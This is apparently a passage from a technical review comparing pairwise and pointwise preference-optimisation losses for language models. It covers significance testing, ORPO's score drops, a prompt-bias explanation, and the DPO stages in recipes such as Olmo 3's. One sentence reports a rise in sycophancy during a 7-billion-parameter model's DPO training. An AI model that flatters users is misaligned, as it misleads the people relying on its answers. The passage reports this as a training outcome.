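The researchers' significance test calculates how often a random division of the eight methods into two groups of four would produce a gap at least as large as the real one. At 8 billion parameters, the real division gave the largest gap of the 70 possible, so the p-value is 1/70, or 0.014, the smallest this test can return. This means that every method in one group scored higher than every method in the other, but a gap of half a point could produce the same p-value. All four chat measures gave 0.014 at this size, but they are not independent confirmations, because they score the same eight models.

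Stronger evidence comes from comparing pairwise and pointwise losses that use the same score. ORPO (pairwise) and ASFT (pointwise) both use log-odds, and ORPO's win rate with the 8-billion-parameter Llama was 7.4 points higher than ASFT's. The researchers also tested the score from AlphaPO, another DPO variant, in both kinds of loss. The pairwise version was 0.2 points better on mathematics at 7 billion parameters and 2.4 points better at 14 billion. Whether a loss used log-ratios or log-odds made no consistent difference. Earlier modular studies such as *RainbowPO* mostly varied the score or the margin within pairwise losses, so they didn't isolate the effect of choosing a pairwise or pointwise loss.

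Training with a pairwise loss can still make a model much worse. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained three instruction-tuned models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with six methods. ORPO cut Llama-3.2-3B's MT-Bench score from 6.33 to 2.12 and Qwen3-4B's from 7.35 to 5.41. DPO, SimPO, KTO, PPO and GRPO kept every model within 0.3 points of its starting score. The cause is more likely ORPO's settings or its supervised term than its pairwise loss, because DPO and SimPO also use pairwise losses.

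Sinha and colleagues also used simple classifiers to predict from the models' hidden states which response people preferred. The classifiers did better after KTO training and, for Llama and Qwen, worse after DPO. Yet Llama and Qwen scored slightly higher on MT-Bench with DPO than with KTO, so the classifiers' performance was a poor guide to the quality of the answers.

### Why might pointwise losses do worse?

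Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses use part of a model's capacity to learn each prompt's average score, or *bias*, which doesn't affect how the responses to that prompt are ranked. The bias varies because some prompts have only high-scoring responses in the data and others have only low-scoring ones. Adding the same amount to both scores in a pair leaves their difference unchanged, so a pairwise loss doesn't train the model to change the bias.

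A pointwise loss does. For the simplest one, $-\log\sigma(r_w)-\log\sigma(-r_l)$, the effect of raising both scores together is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial r_w}+\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial r_l}=\sigma(r_w)+\sigma(r_l)-1$$

If the scores are 0.5 and −0.5, this sum is zero. If they are 3 and 2, they still differ by 1, but this sum is 0.83, so training pushes the scores down overall. A model with limited capacity may then learn less from the pairs it still ranks wrongly.

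The researchers tested the idea on tiny networks that learned to rank pairs of numbers. In one version, half of the prompts added 0.9 to both numbers in the pair, which created a bias. All the losses were equally accurate without this bias. In the biased version, pointwise losses removed more of the bias from the learned scores than pairwise losses did, but this didn't make them more accurate. The two types were about equally accurate in networks with one hidden unit, pointwise losses were less accurate with three, and the two were equally accurate again with more than four.

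This fits the Llama results if chat is too hard to leave the 3-billion-parameter model any spare capacity, summarisation is easy for it, and chat is moderately hard for the 8-billion-parameter model. But the researchers did not measure difficulty separately, and almost any results could fit if they assign difficulty after seeing them. In direct measurements on the Llama models, prompt bias was higher after pairwise training at 8 billion parameters, as the account predicts, but the results at 3 billion were mixed. A stronger test would be to train much larger models on the same chat data, where the account predicts the gap will close again.

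### What do released models use?

Several recently documented models keep DPO's loss but differ in where the pairs come from and what training follows. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, has one of the most detailed recipes. To train its reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think, the developers first ran supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million examples. They then assembled 200,000 delta-learning pairs, in which Qwen3-32B generated the chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one, both with reasoning included. They filtered only the chosen responses, because an error in a rejected one might make the contrast more useful.

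One epoch of DPO followed, then reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts with a modified form of GRPO. Answer checkers, program tests and a judge model supplied the rewards. This last stage had no KL penalty, so nothing in its objective kept the model close to the DPO checkpoint.

Olmo 3 Think's developers chose its preference pairs partly for practical reasons. Tülu 3, an earlier model from the same institute, had used judged responses from a varied pool, but the developers couldn't assemble a similar pool because few open models had visible reasoning at the time. Training for SmolLM3, one of the few earlier reasoning models with a preference stage, ended after that stage, without reinforcement learning.

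*Olmo 3* tests whether the DPO stage was worth having. These are single-run averages over ten benchmarks for the 7-billion-parameter Think model:

| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 71.9 |
| SFT, DPO, then reinforcement learning | 74.1 |

In a separate test, an earlier SFT checkpoint averaged 70.3. More supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses lowered the average to 64.5, while DPO on the full pairs instead raised it to 72.9. The earlier delta learning experiments showed the same pattern.

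DPO also increased the share of problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts. This is hard to reconcile with the view that preference training mostly refines style. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on reinforcement learning, says that preference tuning works well for taste but poorly for correctness, and that developers often skip it for reasoning and agent models. Zhao and colleagues likewise say in their survey of post-training that offline preference optimisation usually improves behaviour already within a model's reach. The AIME result suggests that DPO made some correct solutions likely enough to appear within 32 attempts, although the model may already have had a very small chance of writing them.

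The benefits varied by task, and later training didn't always preserve them. Each cell gives the score after SFT, after DPO and after reinforcement learning:

| Model | AIME 2025 | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think 7B | 57.6 → 62.7 → 64.6 | 77.9 → 75.9 → 88.2 | 43.9 → 50.6 → 52.1 |
| Think 32B (version 3.1) | 66.2 → 70.7 → 78.1 | 83.9 → 80.6 → 93.8 | 69.1 → 78.6 → 69.1 |
| Instruct 7B | 7.2 → 20.4 → 32.5 | 81.7 → 82.0 → 85.6 | 21.8 → 43.3 → 40.9 |
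| Instruct 32B (version 3.1) | 8.2 → 23.3 → 57.9 | 87.7 → 87.3 → 88.8 | 42.2 → 69.7 → 59.8 |

DPO improved mathematics and chat in all four models but did little for precise instruction-following, which reinforcement learning then improved. Longer reinforcement learning raised the 32-billion-parameter Think model's mathematics score further but erased its gain on AlpacaEval 2. These benchmarks did not show the rise in sycophancy during the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model's DPO stage.

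#### What the Olmo 3 developers learned about pairs

Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without visible reasoning, started from the Think model's SFT checkpoint and trained on a mixture of source-labelled and judged pairs. The developers first tried to update the judged pairs by replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as the judge and using newer models to write the responses. The new pairs worked no better, and sometimes worse, than those from the previous generation, OLMo 2.

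The likely reason is that almost every model in the pool now wrote good responses. The developers then included weaker models in every comparison and always used the worst response as the rejected one. The resulting data beat the OLMo 2 data. This fits the delta learning account better than it fits Pan and colleagues' finding that worse rejected responses add little. Combining judged and source-labelled pairs worked better than using either alone.

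Adding more pairs didn't always help. Performance on different tasks peaked at different dataset sizes, and adding coding prompts lowered coding scores. The developers therefore tuned the number of pairs along with the learning rate. Limiting the length difference within pairs lowered mathematics scores after DPO but led to a better model after reinforcement learning. The developers suggest that a 7-billion-parameter model that gives shorter answers could make better use of the 8,000-token limit during reinforcement learning.

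#### Other recipes from 2026

Some developers use the DPO loss without a fixed dataset. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes instruction-tuned models that learned from a larger model's outputs during SFT and were then trained with online DPO. For each prompt, the current policy writes two responses, and a pairwise reward model picks the better one. The developers report that this matched human preferences significantly better than SFT alone or offline DPO. Their result agrees with the controlled comparisons of online and offline training.

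*Thomson* (2026) argues for keeping an offline stage before reinforcement learning. Its developers started with a checkpoint that had gone through additional pre-training. They ran DPO on a broad mixture of preference data, then again on synthetic examples of long research tasks. They argue that stored preference pairs teach things like the model's identity and output format more efficiently than trial and error does. Reinforcement learning then starts from a model that has already learned them.

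*Rufus-Air* (2026) uses 75,815 prompts from the preference dataset HH-RLHF but doesn't train on the stored responses or human labels. Instead, the model writes new responses, an open reward model scores them, and GRPO uses the scores to update the model. Its developers left out prompts that test instruction-following or tool use, because the reward model couldn't reliably judge whether a response met complex requirements.

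These recipes don't show whether the leading proprietary models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google go through an offline preference stage or, if they do, which pairs, labels, loss and reference model it uses.
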